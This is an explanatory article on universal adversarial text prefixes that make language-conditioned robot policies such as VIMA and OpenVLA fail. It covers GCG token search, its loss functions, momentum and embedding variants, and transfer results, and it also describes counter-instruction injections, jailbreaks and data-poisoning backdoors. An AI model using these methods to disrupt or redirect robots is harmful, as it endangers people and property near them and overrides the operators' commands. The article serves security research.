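# Universal adversarial prompt prefixes against language-conditioned robot policies

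## What is a universal adversarial prefix, and how does a robot policy read a command?

A universal adversarial prefix is a short string of text that makes a robot act wrongly when placed before a command. The same string works on many different commands. It usually looks like nonsense, because it is a run of word fragments that an optimisation procedure picked for their effect on a particular model. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Intermediate Features in Adversarial Attacks*, describe a simple case from a simulator. A robot arm correctly followed a command to put a yellow square in a bowl, but grasped a red object when the string was placed before the same command. The attackers had searched for text that made the correct action unlikely, without choosing what the arm would do instead.

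The software that drove the arm is a language-conditioned policy, meaning a trained model that takes a written command and current observations (mostly camera images) and returns the robot's next movement. One such policy can do many jobs, where older systems needed a separate model for each. Engineers usually train these policies by imitation learning. They collect demonstrations, each of which pairs a command with a record of what the cameras saw and what an expert did, and they adjust the model until it assigns a high probability to the expert's actions. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, a paper on a household robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, write the objective in a form that reduces, for one action at a time, to

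$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(a_t,\,o_t,\,\ell)\sim\mathcal{D}} \; \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $o_t$ the observation at step $t$, $\ell$ the instruction, $a_t$ the expert's action and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The objective covers commands like those in the demonstrations, so it does not directly constrain what the model does when two dozen stray word fragments precede a command.

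An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a trained model err. In a photograph, the alteration can be a faint change to every pixel. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A token can't be changed faintly, so attacks on text insert, swap or append whole tokens.

Let $p$ be the user's command, $h$ the history of the episode so far, $p_a$ the prefix, and $p_a \oplus p$ the prefix followed by the command. Zhao and colleagues look for a single $p_a$ that makes $\pi_\theta(a^* \mid p_a \oplus p, h)$ small for any $p$, where $a^*$ is the correct action that the same policy produces from the command alone. The prefix is called "universal" because it is meant to work with any command, even though they optimised each of their prefixes on one demonstration of one task.

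### Where the idea came from

The idea began with images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found that a single very small pattern could make an image classifier mislabel most natural photographs it was added to, and that it also worked well on other neural networks. They took this as a sign that a classifier's boundaries between categories are geometrically related from one image to the next, so that a change in a single direction crosses many of them.

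Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, carried the idea over to text. Their trigger is a token sequence that an attacker joins to the front or end of any input from a dataset, and it solves

$$\arg\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t_{adv};\, t))\big]$$

The attacker looks for the trigger $t_{adv}$ that minimizes the loss $\mathcal{L}$ between the output of the model $f$ and a chosen wrong answer $\tilde{y}$, averaged over inputs $t$. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, single-word triggers cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on the pairs where it does. Wallace and colleagues also made a security argument that later authors have repeated. Finding a universal trigger may require full access to a model, but using one requires none, so anyone can paste in a trigger that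 someone else found.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues applied the same idea to chatbots. They introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method that improves a string by repeatedly swapping single tokens, and used it to find suffixes that made chat models answer requests they would otherwise refuse. A suffix they optimised on many requests and two open models also worked on the then-public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

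Zhao and colleagues then applied GCG to a robot policy. Meanwhile, researchers have continued to work on images. *UniTexture* (2026) presents a texture that covers a three-dimensional object and disrupts robot policies across tasks. The search for this texture aims to cause actions the attacker selects.

### From command to movement in VIMA

Zhao and colleagues attacked VIMA, a policy that Jiang, Gupta and colleagues introduced in *VIMA* (2022) along with VIMA-Bench, a simulated suite of 17 tabletop task templates. VIMA learned by imitating 650,000 successful demonstrations, 50,000 for each of 13 tasks. These came from scripted programs that could look up the exact position of every object.

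A VIMA command mixes words with pictures. The template that matches the yellow-square case has the phrases "Put the" and "into the", each followed by a picture of an object, so the command need not contain the word "yellow". An attacker who controls only the text cannot change either picture but can still send the arm to the wrong object.

The first stage turns this mixture into numbers. A tokeniser cuts the words into tokens, and a lookup table replaces each token with a vector of 768 numbers. A vision network converts each picture into a vector of the same size. The sequence then passes through the encoder of T5, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text. Jiang and colleagues retrained only its last two layers. Each layer applies self-attention, which replaces the vector at every position $i$ with a weighted average $y_i = \sum_j w_{i,j}\,x_j$ of the vectors at all positions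 $j$. After several layers, the vector for "into" carries information about the rest of the command, including the pictures, and about any prefix.

A second network, the controller, keeps a running history of the episode. At each step the history gains a token for each object that the cameras see from the front and from above, typically three to eight objects, and a token for the action the arm has just taken. Cross-attention connects this history to the encoded command:

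$$\mathcal{H}' = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_{\mathcal{H}} K_{\mathcal{P}}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_{\mathcal{P}}$$

The queries $Q_{\mathcal{H}}$ come from the history, the keys $K_{\mathcal{P}}$ and values $V_{\mathcal{P}}$ come from the command, and $d$ is the length of the vectors. For each item in the history, the controller scores every token of the command for relevance, uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the command's values into the item in those proportions. Prefix tokens are weighted in the same way as the real words, so any weight they receive leaves less for those words. The controller alternates cross-attention with self-attention over the history, 11 times in the 200-million-parameter version, and its last output vector is the predicted action token.

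VIMA then turns that vector into a movement. Each action is a complete pick-and-place or a complete push, defined by two poses. For pick-and-place, these are where to pick the object up and where to put it down. Six small networks called heads predict each pose, two for position and four for rotation. Each head selects one bin from a fixed set, with 50 bins along the table's x-axis, 100 along the y-axis and 50 for each component of the rotation. A linear formula converts the chosen bins back into coordinates. This procedure is called action discretisation. In the opening case, it produced a pick position over the red object.

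Zhao and colleagues write the policy as $\pi_\theta(p,h) = D_a(D_c(E(p),h))$, where $E$ is the encoder, $D_c$ is the controller and $D_a$ is the heads. Values are continuous up to the output of $D_c$, but the heads then round them to discrete bins. A slight disturbance may therefore leave the movement unchanged. They attribute the weak results they got from unmodified attacks designed for language models to this rounding.

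Random damage to a command also has little effect on VIMA. When Jiang and colleagues replaced random words with a marker for an unknown word, the success rate at the easiest level of the benchmark fell from 81.5% to 80.8%. When they swapped words at random, it fell to 78.2%. They attribute this robustness to the pretrained T5 encoder. The results suggest that an attacker has to search for a harmful string rather than rely on noise, but they do not directly measure resistance to prefixes, because neither test put extra text in front of an intact command.

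### Models that emit action tokens or continuous movements

Much of the later work concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are pretrained vision-language models trained further on robot data. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a widely used open VLA with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. Image patches and command tokens enter the language model Llama 2 as one sequence, without a separate command encoder or cross-attention. Llama 2 then generates the robot's action as tokens, the same way it generates text. Each action has seven dimensions, each divided into 256 bins, and the 256 least-used tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary represent those bins.

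Other VLAs do not use bins. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) replaces OpenVLA's output layer with a small network that returns continuous values. The π0.5 model of Black and colleagues first writes a subtask. Given "put away the dishes", it might write "pick up the plate". It then starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into a short sequence of movements, a technique called flow matching. In Black and colleagues' equations, the movement depends on the subtask and the observation, but not directly on the original command. If a deployed system follows those equations, text that an attacker adds to the command can affect the arm only by changing the subtask. However, because these models do not choose a bin, small disturbances to a vector may still affect the motors.

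VLAs also go back to the command far more often than a person would. As *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) explains, OpenVLA receives one image and the instruction at each time step, with no memory of earlier images. It runs at about six steps per second on a high-end consumer graphics card, so half a minute of movement involves about 180 passes over the same text. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe the resulting loop with a recursion. If the model's whole output is executed before the next query, it simplifies to

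$$s_{k+1} = F\big(s_k,\; \Pi_\theta(\tau,\, g(s_k))\big)$$

The state of the world at replanning step $k$ is $s_k$, the robot's observation of it is $g(s_k)$, the policy is $\Pi_\theta$, and the physics is $F$. The text $\tau$ has no index $k$ because it stays the same throughout. A string added to it affects every decision in the episode directly, and also indirectly, since each wrong movement changes what the cameras record next. The effect is milder in VIMA, whose controller also reads the encoded command before every action but takes far fewer actions, because each one is a complete pick-and-place.

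### What changes with position

Whether added text goes before or after the command matters much more in some models than in others, because models differ in which tokens may attend to which. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced T5, describes the alternatives. T5's encoder uses a fully visible pattern, in which every position draws on every other. A left-to-right model such as Llama 2 uses a causal pattern, which sets $w_{i,j}$, the weight position $i$ gives to position $j$, to zero whenever $j$ comes after $i$. The vector for a word then depends only on that word and the text before it.

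In a causal model, then, a prefix can alter the internal representation of every command word after it, while a suffix leaves the vectors for "put the bowl on the stove" unchanged. The suffix can still change what the robot does, because the model produces its action tokens last, and those attend to both the command and the suffix. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) justifies its suffix attacks on VLAs similarly, citing the model's reliance on the final tokens before it generates an action.

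| Model | Which command tokens attend to which | Text before the command | Text after the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIMA | Each to all | Can alter every command word | Can alter every command word |
| OpenVLA | Each to earlier ones only | Can alter every command word | Leaves command words unchanged, can still alter actions |
| π0.5 | Each to all | Can alter every command word | Can alter every command word |

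VIMA's attention pattern did not require Zhao and colleagues to put their string at the front. Position does have another effect, however, because VIMA adds a learned position vector to each token of the encoded command before cross-attention. A 25-token prefix therefore changes the vector added to each command word by moving the word 25 places along, while a suffix moves none of them. Any prefix of that length causes the same shift, whether it is optimised or random. This is one reason to compare an optimised prefix with a random prefix of equal length as well as with the bare command.

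### Neighbouring attacks

Several other attacks also work through the text a robot receives, and results for one do not automatically apply to another. The simplest is a counter-instruction. *When Alignment Fails* tests sentences that tell the model to disregard the previous message and do something else, or that begin by telling it to play an antagonistic agent. When these sentences work, they work through their meaning. A person reading them would see the trick, and a robot that obeyed them would be following the wrong person's instructions. A universal prefix contains no alternative instruction that a reader could identify.

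Jailbreaks have a different purpose. *State Backdoor* (2026) divides attacks on VLAs into backdoors, adversarial attacks and jailbreaks, and uses the last term only for attempts to bypass a model's safety training so that it carries out a command it should reject. In the yellow-square case, the command is harmless, so the policy has nothing to refuse. *State Backdoor* treats such safety training as typical of VLAs, but this fits poorly with the two models described above. Jiang and colleagues and *OpenVLA* describe training by imitating demonstrations of tasks, with no step that teaches refusal. Prefix attacks on robot policies inherit their method, GCG, from chatbot jailbreaks.

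A backdoor is the hardest of these to distinguish from a universal prefix by behaviour alone, because in both cases the misbehaviour follows a particular string. To plant a backdoor, the attacker tampers with training so that the model learns to link a trigger to a target behaviour. *AttackVLA* (2025) does this with poisoned data, over 50,000 training steps for OpenVLA, and finds that a text-only trigger works better than one that combines text and image. Because training creates the link, the attacker can choose almost any trigger, whereas someone looking for a universal prefix has to find a string that already makes the unmodified model misbehave.

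Other attacks edit one specific command. Puthumanaillam and colleagues look for a small change, such as a misspelling, that still reads as the original instruction but sends the robot somewhere else. They rule out plain statements of the attacker's goal and appended "corrections" to the command, because these merely replace the task. Their search starts from a particular instruction and alternative goal. The resulting edit can be much harder to notice than a line of gibberish, but it doesn't give the attacker a string to reuse on other commands.

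### Failure, redirection and transfer

Zhao and colleagues run an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the robot fails at its task in any way. The robot fails if it doesn't finish within a fixed number of steps or if it makes unintended contact with other objects. Targeted redirection has much stricter criteria for success. Puthumanaillam and colleagues count an attack on "put the bowl on the stove" as successful only if the bowl ends up on the plate the attacker chose, the original task fails, and the text still reads as the original command.

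Some attacks do more than make the robot fail but stop short of controlling the outcome. Puthumanaillam and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which Jones and colleagues used GCG suffixes to make OpenVLA produce a particular low-level action and keep producing it as the images changed. This gives the attacker control over a movement, but moving a bowl to a plate requires a reach, a grasp, a lift, a transfer and a release in the right order, which repeating a single movement can't achieve.

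In text classification, Wallace and colleagues found triggers that were universal and also forced an answer of their choice. Text attacks on robots have so far not combined the two. Universal prefixes make robots fail, but text that produces an end state chosen by the attacker is found by a separate search for each episode.

The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks also affects how to interpret the attack success rate (ASR), the share of episodes that count as successful attacks. A high ASR is hard to reach by accident in targeted redirection, but an untargeted ASR includes every episode the robot would have failed anyway. The largest VIMA model fails 18.5% of episodes at the benchmark's easiest level with no attacker present, so an attack with an untargeted ASR of 20% on similar episodes might have had almost no effect. A fairer measure is the net effect, which is the failure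 rate under the optimised prefix minus the failure rate under a random one, in percentage points. If the robot fails a task 85% of the time under both prefixes, the untargeted ASR is 85% but the net effect is zero.

Attacks also differ in the access they require. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how changing each token would change the output. A grey-box attacker has this access only for a related model, and a black-box attacker can only observe behaviour. The hand-written injections in *When Alignment Fails* need no access to weights or gradients. GCG needs gradients from some model, so a prefix found with it can threaten a closed system only if it transfers from an open one.

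This carrying over is called transfer. Claims of universality tend to blur its several senses, but a prefix that transfers in one sense may not transfer in another. A prefix may transfer across commands, including commands for different tasks, which is the sense used in the definition. It may also transfer across scenes, where the objects are different or in different places. The easiest level of VIMA-Bench tests a narrow form of this, since every command appeared word for word in training and only the placement of the objects is new. Cross-model transfer means that a prefix optimised on one model also causes failures in another.

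Transfer between models depends heavily on how different the models are. Zhao and colleagues tested prefixes from the 200-million-parameter VIMA on a 92-million-parameter version (both figures count only the controller). The two versions use the same tokeniser and T5 encoder design, and they start from the same pretrained encoder weights, of which only the last two layers change in training. A prefix that works mainly by disrupting the encoder would therefore be acting on nearly the same encoder in both models. Transfer from VIMA to OpenVLA would be a much harder test, because the two have different language models and different tokenisers, which would split the same string into different tokens.

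## How is such a prefix found?

In November 2024, Zhao and colleagues published the earliest known method for finding universal prefixes against a language-conditioned robot policy. It assumes the attacker has white-box access to VIMA. They designed their own loss, a number that falls as the policy's output gets further from the correct action $a^*$, and used GCG to choose the tokens of a prefix $p_a$ that lowers it.

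The attacker needs no labelled examples because $a^*$ comes from the policy itself. A minor drawback is that moving the policy away from its usual action may do no harm when it would have failed anyway.

Each prefix came from a single demonstration, so the loss covered only one command. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* describes a version of GCG that optimises one suffix for several requests. It sums the losses and gradients across the training requests and adds a new request only once the current suffix works on the earlier ones. On the chat model Llama-2-7B-Chat, a suffix optimised on 25 harmful requests worked on 88% of them and on 84% of 100 new ones. Suffixes optimised for a single request worked 56% of the time. If robot policies behave similarly, a search over many commands could find stronger prefixes than those Zhao and colleagues report.

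### Three ways to score a prefix

VIMA's controller $D_c$ produces a continuous vector, and its heads $D_a$ turn that vector into bins. An attacker can measure the effect of a prefix after the heads or before them. The output loss measures it after:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{discrete}} = -\lVert \pi_\theta(p_a \oplus p, h) - a^* \rVert^2$$

The double bars are the distance between the action under the prefix and the correct action. Because of the minus sign, a lower loss means a larger distance. A gradient-based search cannot use this formula directly. The chosen bin stays the same under most small changes and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. For attacks on the output, Zhao and colleagues therefore use the probabilities that the heads assign to the bins, which change smoothly.

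The continuous loss skips the heads and compares the controller's output vectors with and without the prefix. Each vector has 768 numbers in the largest VIMA model.

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{continuous}} = -\lVert D_c(p_a \oplus p, h) - D_c(p, h) \rVert^2$$

The self-attention loss looks further back in the network:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{self-attn}} = -\lVert F_s(p_a \oplus p, h) - F_s(p, h) \rVert^2$$

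Here $F_s$ contains the features of all intermediate self-attention layers. In the controller, these layers process the history of the episode, which contains the same items with and without the prefix, so the two sets of features line up. Zhao and colleagues chose self-attention because it mixes information across a sequence, and they expected a small change in one place to spread.

Their full method combines the two losses that bypass the heads:

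$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{continuous}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{self-attn}}, \qquad \alpha = 1,\; \beta = 20$$

The formulas use squared distances, but the implementation uses cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. A prefix that only doubled the length of the action vector would lower the loss in the formula but not the loss that Zhao and colleagues computed. The influence of the self-attention term depends on how far each kind of feature typically rotates as well as on the term's weight of 20, so the weight alone does not make it twenty times as influential.

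Zhao and colleagues call this approach adversarial distillation. In ordinary knowledge distillation, engineers train a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" model, and training it to match the teacher's intermediate features as well helps the outputs match. In the attack, the teacher is the policy given the bare command, and the student is the same policy given the prefixed command. The search keeps the policy's weights fixed and changes only the prefix, pushing the student's outputs and features away from the teacher's.

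The analogy is weaker in this direction. Two runs of a policy with the same final action vector must choose the same bins, but runs with different intermediate features may also choose the same bins, because later layers can cancel or ignore the difference. A low self-attention loss therefore doesn't guarantee a wrong movement.

AttnGCG, an attack on chat models, uses attention in a related way. *Claudini* (2026), a comparison of attack algorithms for language models, describes it as adding a term, with a weight of 100, that rewards the model's response for attending to the adversarial suffix. Zhao and colleagues' term is less specific because it rewards any change in the features, whichever tokens the model attends to.

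### Searching one token at a time

Once the loss is defined, the attacker has to choose the tokens. Tokens can't be changed by small amounts, so GCG uses the gradient only to pick candidate swaps, which it then tests with real tokens. Zhao and colleagues start from a random prefix, usually of 25 tokens, and repeat the following steps 300 times.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the prefix. For this purpose, GCG represents each token as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current token and 0 for the rest. The model multiplies this vector by its embedding table to look up the token's own vector, so the loss has a gradient for every entry, including those of tokens not currently in the prefix.
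2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens whose gradients predict the largest drop in the loss.
3. Make 64 copies of the prefix and change one token in each, choosing the position at random and the new token at random from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model forward on each copy to get its exact loss.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss as the new prefix.

The predicted drop comes from a straight-line approximation. *TAO-Attack* (2026), a paper on improving jailbreak searches, writes the gradient entry for token $v$ at position $i$ as

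$$g_{vi} = \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i}\mathcal{L}^{\top}\,\mathbf{e}_v$$

where $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the embedding of the current token and $\mathbf{e}_v$ that of the candidate. One backward pass through the network gives these values for every token at every position. The more negative the value, the larger the predicted drop. The prediction may be poor, because a swap is a jump and the loss can curve along the way, so GCG checks the candidates exactly before it accepts one. It does not compare them with the current prefix, however. In the published algorithm, the best of the new copies always replaces the old string, even if its loss is higher.

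T5's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so there are more than $10^{112}$ possible 25-token prefixes. At each step, there are about 800,000 possible single-token swaps (25 positions times 32,000 tokens). The shortlists cut this to 6,400 (25 times 256), and the search tries 64 of those at random, or 1%. Over 300 steps, it makes 19,200 evaluations. Each step changes at most one token, so each position changes at most 12 times on average.

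The original work, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used 512 trials per step for 500 steps on strings of 20 tokens. That made 256,000 evaluations, 13 times as many as Zhao and colleagues made. The differences between Zhao and colleagues' losses may partly reflect how quickly each one makes progress, and a longer search might narrow those differences or change the order of the losses.

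Spreading the trials over all positions makes the search much more successful. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, picks one position at each step and tries replacements only there. With the same number of trials, AutoPrompt got the chat model Vicuna-7B to output an exact target string in 25% of cases, while GCG did so in 88%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt succeeded in 3% of cases and GCG in 57%.

The loss uses the history $h$ from a demonstration, so the attacker can optimise the prefix without running the robot or a simulator. The loss therefore does not measure what happens after the first wrong movement, when the cameras begin to show scenes that are not in the demonstration.

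### Does rounding to bins protect the policy?

Zhao and colleagues argue that rounding to bins protects VIMA. As a toy example, suppose a head selects the arm's position along the table's x-axis and only three bins are in contention. The head gives each bin a score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

| Bin | Score, bare command | Probability | Score, with prefix | Probability |
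|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 11% | 2.6 | 33% |
| 21 | 4.0 | 84% | 3.2 | 60% |
| 22 | 1.0 | 4% | 1.0 | 7% |

The prefix has shifted the scores considerably, but bin 21 still has the highest score, so the arm moves exactly as before. If the scores for bins 20 and 21 then reached 3.0 and 2.9, the head would switch to bin 20. Even then, the arm would be off by only one bin out of 50, which might be close enough to pick up the object.

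So discretisation absorbs small disturbances when the robot acts, but it is less clear that it hinders the attacker's search. In the example, the probability of the correct bin fell from 84% to 60%, and a loss computed from the probabilities reflects that drop. The search can keep the swap that caused it and look for another. Gradients shrink when the policy is very confident, but GCG uses them only to rank tokens, and the ranking stays the same unless the numbers become too small for the computer to tell apart. The heads stay in place when the robot runs, so a prefix found with the continuous loss still has to push the scores across a bin boundary, like any other prefix.

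Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence in an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method at a time. The figures below are untargeted ASRs.

| Loss used in the search | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 48 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 19% | 34% | 51% |
| Continuous | 29% | 51% | 53% |
| Continuous and cross-attention | 33% | 41% | 56% |
| Continuous and self-attention | 34% | 47% | 69% |

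The results at 10 and 25 tokens fit the discretisation argument, since moving the loss from the output to the continuous vector raises the ASR by 10 and 17 points respectively. A random prefix of 25 tokens has an average ASR of about 21%, and Zhao and colleagues found that the length of a random prefix makes little difference. At 10 tokens, the output loss was therefore essentially no better than a random prefix. At 25 tokens, it raised the ASR about 13 points above that of a random prefix, compared with 30 for the continuous loss.

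At 48 tokens, the advantage of the continuous loss shrinks to 2 points, although the policy still rounds its actions to the same bins. Perhaps a long prefix disturbs the controller enough to push its actions across bin boundaries under either loss. In that case, rounding would mainly hinder short prefixes. But the output loss reached 51% by using the probabilities, so rounding cannot fully explain weak attacks.

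The two losses differ in more than the rounding. Each head specified by Jiang and colleagues passes the action vector through two hidden layers of 512 units before scoring the bins. The gradient of the output loss must pass back through both those layers and the softmax, while the gradient of the continuous loss passes through neither. The ablation does not include a loss computed from the raw scores, after the hidden layers but before the softmax, which would help to separate the two effects.

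The self-attention term helps less consistently than the headline result suggests. Adding it to the continuous loss raises the ASR by 5 points at 10 tokens, lowers it by 4 at 25 and raises it by 16 at 48. Zhao and colleagues used 25 tokens for their main comparison with other attacks, a length at which their full method did worse than the continuous loss alone. Adding cross-attention features instead lowers the ASR by 10 points at 25 tokens.

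It is unclear why a term would help at one length and hurt at another. A difference in features doesn't always affect the output of later layers, so a heavily weighted self-attention term may sometimes favour swaps that change the features but not the action. The results may also be due to chance. The main results average three runs with different random seeds. If the ablation does the same, each figure covers thousands of episodes but only three searches, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how much the searches varied. The 4-point loss at 25 tokens could easily be noise. The strongest evidence for the self-attention term is the 16-point gain at 48 tokens.

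### Momentum

Zhao and colleagues also compared their method with a variant of GCG from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*. Prompt injection hides text in material that a chatbot will process, such as a document that a user wants to summarise. The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, so the same text has to work with many instructions. Liu and colleagues add up the loss over a small set of instructions and documents, and they give the search a memory of earlier gradients:

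$$G_t \leftarrow G_t + \delta\,G_{t-1}$$

The gradient at the current step is $G_t$, and the momentum weight $\delta$ controls how much of the previous step's gradient, $G_{t-1}$, to add to it. GCG then draws its shortlists from this sum, which favours tokens that have looked promising for several steps over tokens that look promising only with the current string. Both papers set $\delta$ to 1. In the algorithm as written, $G_{t-1}$ already contains the gradients before it, so with a weight of 1, old gradients never fade. By step 300, the shortlists reflect the gradients of every prefix so far, most of which the search has since replaced. The exact check on each candidate limits the damage from these outdated gradients.

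On VIMA, momentum raised the average ASR from 35.3% to 39.6% at 25 tokens, while Zhao and colleagues' full method reached 47.1%. Results varied widely between tasks, and momentum GCG did better than the full method on four of the 13. Liu and colleagues designed momentum for searches over varied inputs, but a search on a single demonstration has no such variety.

More importantly, the full method differs from momentum GCG in both its loss and its lack of momentum. It used plain GCG with a continuous loss, whereas the separate tests of plain GCG and momentum GCG both used the output probabilities. Its 7.5-point lead over momentum GCG therefore does not show that momentum is unhelpful. An attacker could combine momentum with the continuous loss, but Zhao and colleagues do not report testing this.

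### Why gradient descent loses its gains

The attacker can also use gradient descent to adjust the prefix's embeddings freely, without requiring them to match real tokens, and replace each one with a similar embedding from the vocabulary at the end. Zhao and colleagues tested this approach with 3,000 rounds of optimisation and got an average ASR of 19.0%, slightly below the 20.8% of a random prefix.

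They suspect that replacing the optimised embeddings with real tokens at the end undoes the optimisation. Gradient descent can move an embedding anywhere in a space of 768 dimensions, but only about 32,000 points there correspond to tokens, so the best position it finds will usually lie between tokens. Suppose, in one dimension, that two tokens have embeddings 0 and 1 and that the loss is lowest at 0.5. Gradient descent settles at 0.5, but the attacker must then use one of the two tokens, and neither is necessarily better than the starting point. A prefix of 25 tokens requires 25 such replacements at once, and the search never evaluated the resulting string. GCG avoids this problem because it computes every loss from real tokens.

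This result says less about the original method than it appears to. Zhao and colleagues took the approach from Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models*, who attacked image generators. They describe it as a search in continuous space followed by one mapping back to text. Yang and colleagues instead map to real tokens at every step:

$$\mathrm{Proj}_{\psi}(Z)_i = Z_i + \mathrm{sg}(\psi_j - Z_i)$$

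Here $Z_i$ is the continuous embedding at position $i$, and $\psi_j$ is the nearest token embedding. The function sg leaves its input unchanged but has a gradient of zero. The right-hand side therefore equals $\psi_j$, so the model processes a real token, while the gradient passes to $Z_i$ as if it had not been replaced. This is called straight-through estimation. Yang and colleagues also keep the embeddings that gave the lowest loss. Because they measured that loss on real tokens, the final conversion to text does not raise it.

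Their method worked well on image generators. With only four added tokens, it made Stable Diffusion v1.4 replace the requested object with one the attacker chose in 81.8% of images, compared with 43.2% for a competing attack based on GCG. Yang and colleagues also found that the search did worse when the starting embedding was far from any permitted token, because the gradient at the real token is then a poor guide to how to move the embedding. If Zhao and colleagues' implementation matches their description, its failure on VIMA is evidence against replacing tokens once at the end, but not against gradient descent with replacement at every step.

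Replacement at every step does not guarantee success, though. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) introduced PEZ, which also computes each gradient at the nearest real tokens and applies it to a continuous copy. In the tests on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat where GCG produced 88% and 57% of the target strings, PEZ produced none. No published result shows which of these patterns VIMA would follow.

### Cost and reliability

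Since 2024, researchers have improved GCG in ways that could make a prefix search faster or more reliable, though they have worked mainly on language models. The possible savings depend on which parts of the search use the most computation. *Claudini* estimates that a forward pass takes $2N$ operations per token and a backward pass takes $4N$, where $N$ is the number of model parameters. At Zhao and colleagues' settings, each GCG step uses 64 forward passes to test candidates, plus one forward and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Testing candidates therefore accounts for about 96% of the computation.

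*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) removes the backward pass. A separate predictor estimates the gradient from an intermediate layer. The estimate can be rough because GCG still tests the suggested swaps as before. By the same accounting, this would save only about 3% of the computation in a search with 64 trials per step. An attacker would save more by reducing the number of trials.

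For a model as small as VIMA, however, computation is hardly an obstacle. If about 50 tokens pass through its 311 million parameters at each evaluation, the whole search takes roughly $6 \times 10^{14}$ operations. *Claudini* allows $10^{17}$ for attacks on language models, about 160 times as many. Zhao and colleagues ran their experiments on a workstation with a 24-core processor. They note that their loss adds computing time because it uses more features, but the attacker spends this time only once, before using the prefix.

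Reliability is a bigger concern, because GCG depends on the gradient to put useful tokens on the shortlist. *ADAPT* (2026), which searches for text that activates particular features inside language models, identifies this dependence as the method's working assumption. The assumption holds only loosely in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024), which searches for text that corrupts document-retrieval results. It reports that the swap ranked first by the gradient was the best one 9% of the time, and that the best swap was among the top ten 58% of the time. A shortlist of 256 allows for much of this error, but GCG tests only 1% of the shortlisted swaps per step, so it will usually miss the best one.

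*TAO-Attack* traces part of the error to how candidate tokens are ranked. The predicted drop in the loss is the length of the jump to the new token multiplied by how well the jump aligns with the downhill direction. A jump of length 4 with an alignment of 0.3 scores 1.2 and ranks above a jump of length 1 with an alignment of 0.9, which scores 0.9, even though the straight-line prediction is less reliable for the longer jump. *TAO-Attack* proposes judging candidates by direction first and considering length separately.

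Another weakness of GCG is that it tests many candidates at each step but continues from only one, so it can discard a string that looks slightly worse now but would have led to a better one. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) splits the same budget among several short searches, keeps their final strings, and continues from the most promising. This could suit universal prefixes, because the string with the lowest loss on one demonstration may not work best on other commands. In the original experiments with chat models, longer searches kept lowering the loss on the source models, but success on other models began to fall about halfway through.

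Comparing these improvements is difficult because papers often use different losses, string lengths and budgets. *TROPT* (2026) compares 14 search methods in a common framework, where each optimises the same loss over a 20-token string from a random start. *Claudini* gives each method the same number of operations, so methods that need more operations per step get fewer steps. Zhao and colleagues gave plain GCG, momentum GCG and their own method the same 300 steps and 64 trials per step. This equalises the number of prefixes tested, but not the computing time.

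## How far did one prefix carry over to other tasks, scenes and model sizes?

Zhao and colleagues used a single demonstration for all their prefixes, taken from Visual Manipulation, the VIMA-Bench task in which the arm puts one pictured object into another. They then tested the prefixes on the 200-million-parameter VIMA by placing them before commands from that task and the 12 other tasks in VIMA's training data. For each task they ran 150 episodes with each of three random seeds, for a total of 450 episodes per task and 5,850 per attack.

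At 25 tokens, the full method's average attack success rate was 47.1%, against 20.8% for a random prefix. Prefixes from this one demonstration did great damage on three of the other 12 tasks, some damage on four, and no more harm than random text on the remaining five. These results don't support Zhao and colleagues' claim that the prefixes can attack all the other tasks.

### Subtracting the failures that random text also produces

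The raw ASR can be very misleading, as it is for Twist. The command in this task includes pictures of an object before and after it is turned, and the arm has to work out the angle and turn other objects by the same amount, which VIMA does badly. The arm failed 85.6% of Twist episodes under the optimised prefix, the second-highest ASR of any task, but it also failed 84.7% under a random prefix.

The table lists failure rates in percent, with the net effect in percentage points. The rates without a prefix come from a separate evaluation by Jiang and colleagues, and the others from Zhao and colleagues. The net effects are calculated from unrounded rates.

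| Task | No prefix | Random prefix | Optimised prefix | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same Shape: put every object shaped like a container into it | 3.0 | 7.8 | 98.4 | +90.7 |
| Visual Manipulation: put one pictured object into another | 0.0 | 0.7 | 81.8 | +81.1 |
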